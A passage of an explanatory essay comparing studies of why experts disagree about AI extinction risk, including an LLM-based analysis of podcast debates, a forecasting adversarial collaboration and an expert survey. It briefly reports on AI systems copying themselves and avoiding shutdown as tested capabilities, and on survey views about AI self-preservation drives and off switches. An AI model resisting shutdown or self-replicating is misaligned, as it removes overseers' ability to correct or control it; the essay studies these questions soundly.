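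Neither version shows how much each root matters, because the premises have no probabilities. LeCun's and Yampolskiy's estimates of the chance of extinction (below 0.01 per cent and above 99.99 per cent) differ by a factor of about 100 million or more in odds. The list of roots would be the same whether two roots each contributed a factor of 10,000 or one contributed 10 million and the other 10.

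(The confidence scores beside the premises do not fill this gap. They show how sure the software is that the speaker holds the premise, not how sure the speaker is that it's true.)

### Causes and forecasts

Counting roots by type is misleading without a baseline, because people who state many facts have more facts to disagree about. Of LeCun and Yampolskiy's 43 premises, 20 are factual, 8 are causal, 6 are forecasts, 5 are value judgements and 4 are definitions. If conflicts fell on premises at random, 47 per cent of this pair's roots would be factual and 19 per cent causal. Truong and colleagues calculate these shares for every pair, average them, and compare the averages with the shares among the actual roots.

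| Type | Share of premises, 2026 | Share of roots, 2026 | Difference in points (95% interval) | Share of roots, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% | +11.5 (6.4 to 16.9) | 36.9% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% | +15.0 (11.1 to 19.0) | 26.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% | −19.6 (−23.5 to −15.6) | 18.8% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% | −5.4 (−7.9 to −2.7) | 1.2% |
| Definitional | 5.5% | 4.0% | −1.5 (−3.9 to +1.5) | 17.3% |

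Causal claims are the most common kind of root, but forecasts are the most contested relative to how often guests make them. Forecasts' share of the roots is 2.4 times their share of the premises, compared with 1.4 times for causal claims and half for factual premises.

The intervals come from a bootstrap, a way of estimating how much a result would vary with a different sample. Each pessimistic conclusion may appear in up to 87 pairs, so one unusual argument affects many pairs at once, and the bootstrap has to allow for this. The researchers drew 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions at random, allowing repeats. They weighted each pair by multiplying the numbers of times its two conclusions were drawn, then recalculated the differences. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the results for causal roots ran from 6.4 to 16.9 points. This interval is about six times as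 wide as the one they got by treating the pairs as independent. It may still be too narrow, because some guests supplied several conclusions.

The researchers also collected the causal arguments on each side and grouped them under five questions. A single chain can contribute to more than one argument.

| Question | Optimistic arguments (chains) | Pessimistic arguments (chains) |
|---|---|---|
| How quickly can decisive AI capability emerge? | 8 (21) | 5 (35) |
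| Can people engineer an AI's motivation, alignment and control? | 12 (29) | 8 (35) |
| Is the danger human misuse or autonomous AI? | 2 (12) | 7 (16) |
| Will advanced AI protect humanity or succeed it? | 7 (20) | 6 (16) |
| Is precaution premature or overdue? | 9 (19) | 6 (13) |

The 2025 version summed up the whole dispute as "design" versus "emergence". Optimists see AI as something people design, and pessimists see it as something that develops in ways its makers cannot foresee. This summary fits the first two questions well but the last one less well, because people who agree about how AI develops can still disagree about how much evidence should justify a precaution.

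### What people checked and what they did not

Two reviewers checked 200 of the extracted chains and found no invented content. Neither had reservations about 196 of them. This is good evidence that the models can report what guests said, and much better evidence than AMTAIR had for its networks.

No such check covers the next stage, where the models decide which premises conflict and which conflicts are roots. The researchers inspected only 31 of the 21,524 divergences across all the debates, those the software had given a label outside the five types. The only other evidence is that the models tend to agree with one another. For existential risk, both of the first two models found 74 per cent of the final divergences, and they located 60 per cent of them in exactly the same premises. When their findings matched, they assigned the same type 85 per cent of the time. In 73 per cent of cases,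 both agreed with the final decision about what was a root.

The models may agree because they share a bias. In an earlier study by Koçak, Puranam and a colleague, language models diagnosed the sources of conflict in short written scenarios nearly as well as people did, but attributed too many conflicts to differences in causal beliefs. The excess of causal roots, a main finding of the podcast study, would disappear if the models had wrongly labelled 29 per cent of those roots. Twenty people reading a few hundred divergences could check whether the models made that many errors.

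The label for a divergence is often a matter of choice. In the jobs debate, the study compares Sam Altman's forecast that AI will create new jobs with Ray Dalio's causal claim that automation's harms will persist without government intervention. The models classify this divergence as causal, although only one of the premises is. The baseline counts each premise once under its own type, so mixed cases like this can raise the causal share of divergences without either guest making more causal claims.

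The two versions provide another test, since they draw largely on the same interviews. The shares of causal, forecast and factual roots barely changed, but definitions fell from 17 per cent of roots to 4 per cent, and values rose from 1 per cent to 11 per cent. Definitions seemed to be roots almost five times as often as expected by chance in 2025 and slightly less often than expected in 2026, so the two versions support opposite conclusions about whether the two sides are talking past each other.

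Some of the change probably comes from allowing several roots per pair, and some from defining the category of values more broadly. For example, the chemist Lee Cronin and Nick Bostrom disagree over whether anyone can validly assign a probability to an AI catastrophe. The researchers classed this dispute as evaluative, although it concerns standards of evidence rather than what is good for people.

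The baseline also makes disputes about values look rarer than they are. All five of Yampolskiy's value judgements are implicit premises that the models added, such as that the destruction of humanity is bad. Nobody on the podcast is likely to deny this, but each such premise raises the number of evaluative roots that the baseline predicts. The method can still find disputes about values. In the podcast's debate about AI companions and human relationships, 30 per cent of the roots are evaluative, so the lower figure for existential risk is not just a result of the models missing such disputes.

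Pairing every optimist with every pessimist gives a passing remark the same weight as a career's work. One existential-risk pair is Robert Playter, who ran the robot maker Boston Dynamics, and Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI. They diverge on whether blasphemy is a real harm, among other things, but that probably explains little of the disagreement about AI risk.

Even perfect extraction would give only the reasons people offered in public, so finding out what would change their minds requires asking them. An executive on a podcast has customers and regulators to think about, and a campaigner may choose the argument that listeners can follow most easily. Truong and colleagues say they describe expressed reasoning and do not assume it is sincere.

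### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts on the subject. The concerned participants were all experts, referred by the wider effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

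The participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. At the start, the median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.10 per cent among the sceptics and 25 per cent among the concerned group. Lohn's example of two groups with a 250-fold difference uses these figures. By the end, the medians were 0.12 and 20 per cent, and many participants did not attribute their changes to arguments they had heard in the project.

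The groups also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds. One of the strongest was whether METR, which tests AI models, or a similar organisation would find that models had dangerous capabilities, such as copying themselves without human help and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics tended to distrust theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would shift their views. The concerned group would be less worried if years of progress produced no such capabilities.

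The institute estimated that one of its best questions would close only about 5 per cent of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between the median pair. Small numbers are to be expected, because a consistent forecaster's present estimate always equals the average of the estimates they expect to have later. A question can therefore shrink the gap on average only if the groups also disagree about how it will resolve. Suppose they agree, and both give a 50 per cent chance that testers will find these capabilities. The concerned group would move from 20 per cent to 30 if testers find them and to 10 if they don't, while the sceptics would move from 0.12 per cent to 0.2 or 0.04. The gap would then be 29.8 or 9.96 points, which averages 19.88, the same as before.

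The institute found little sign that short-term expectations explained the dispute. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were weak cruxes, although people often debate them. Four longer-term expectations mattered more: how soon AI will far surpass people in every relevant area, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for advanced AI, and how well society will respond.

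The first two expectations closely match the first two questions in the podcast study, and society's response appears there in arguments about oversight and governance. These are forecasts and beliefs about causes, so the collaboration supports the podcast study's main finding and the view that both sides mostly want the same outcome. The third expectation is almost absent from the podcast. Truong and colleagues found only one guest who argued that exterminating humanity would be extremely hard, although the argument was important to the sceptics who spent eight weeks on the subject.

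The collaboration found another source of disagreement, which the five types obscure. The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help to predict the future. This is close to the explanation from Alexander's panel. The podcast study includes examples of this dispute but classifies them under different types, so counting roots by type cannot show that they are the same disagreement. Whether Andreessen thinks doom arguments are testable is classified as factual, and whether Cronin accepts probabilities for doom is classified as evaluative.

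A reader of the institute's summary questioned whether this was a general difference in worldview. The concerned group might trust long arguments only when they are about AI, which would look more like special pleading. The institute had not tested this and listed it for further research.

The institute also reported that each side could summarise the other's arguments well, which suggests that the disagreement was not simply a misunderstanding. But another reader noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the first point the concerned group made in describing its own position, which was that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics may have missed how central this point was. Soares and people who expect humanity to muddle through disagree about the same issue.

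Both groups said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds about AI risk. Peer opinion is unlikely to appear as a premise in a podcast transcript, because guests rarely cite their colleagues' beliefs as a reason for their own.

### A survey of AI experts

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 people with experience in machine learning how far they agreed with nine statements. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe.) The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can switch off an AI that misbehaves. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop a drive for self-preservation and were more worried about catastrophe. This split is similar to the podcast study's contrast between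 design and emergence, but it comes from answers the respondents gave themselves.

The averages by profession give a more detailed picture. The scale runs from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics |
|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 |
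| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 |

The two groups differ much more about the off switch than about whether AI will want to preserve itself. The podcast study puts motivation and control under one question, but these answers suggest they are separate disagreements. An academic may expect an AI to resist being shut down but still expect people to succeed. The comparison is only suggestive, because the sample contained at most about ten safety researchers, and only 10 per cent of the people Field emailed responded.

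Field found that the least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. For example, 63 per cent of all respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the claim about shared intermediate goals that Goertzel questioned. Field suggests that explaining such concepts better would help. It may not help much, since the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration studied the arguments for a median of 80 hours and barely changed their views. Unfamiliarity may explain why some researchers have not thought about the risk, but it does not explain why well-informed people disagree. It is also possible that worrying about AI leads people to read about it.

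In the largest recent panel, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated the probability and severity of 24 risks over three rounds. The study ranked the risks but did not trace why the experts disagreed.

### Which timeline divides them

In the podcast study, the most common optimistic argument about the pace of AI, made by ten guests, is that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. The study records no dates for such claims, and the interviews go back to 2018. An optimist from 2019 and a pessimist from 2025 may have reached different conclusions because only the pessimist had seen ChatGPT. Across all topics, the odds that a conclusion was pessimistic were about 1.5 times as high after ChatGPT's release as before it.

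In Field's survey, 42 per cent agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and this answer was strongly correlated with the others. But the statement combines a forecast of when AGI will arrive with a judgement about whether to worry about it now. Two people who expect AGI in 2060 could respond differently if one thinks safety research needs decades and the other thinks it can wait.

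In the adversarial collaboration, both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90 per cent for the sceptics and 88 per cent for the concerned group. They disagreed much more about when AI would replace humans as the main force that determines what happens in the world. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities, and that many tasks would still require people long after AI could do most cognitive work.

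The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned group 40 per cent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. This covers more outcomes than existential catastrophe by 2100, so the longer period only partly explains why the forecasts were closer. The forecasts date from 2023, and AI has become far more capable since. The two groups would have agreed if they had been asked only whether AI would surpass people at most cognitive work this century.
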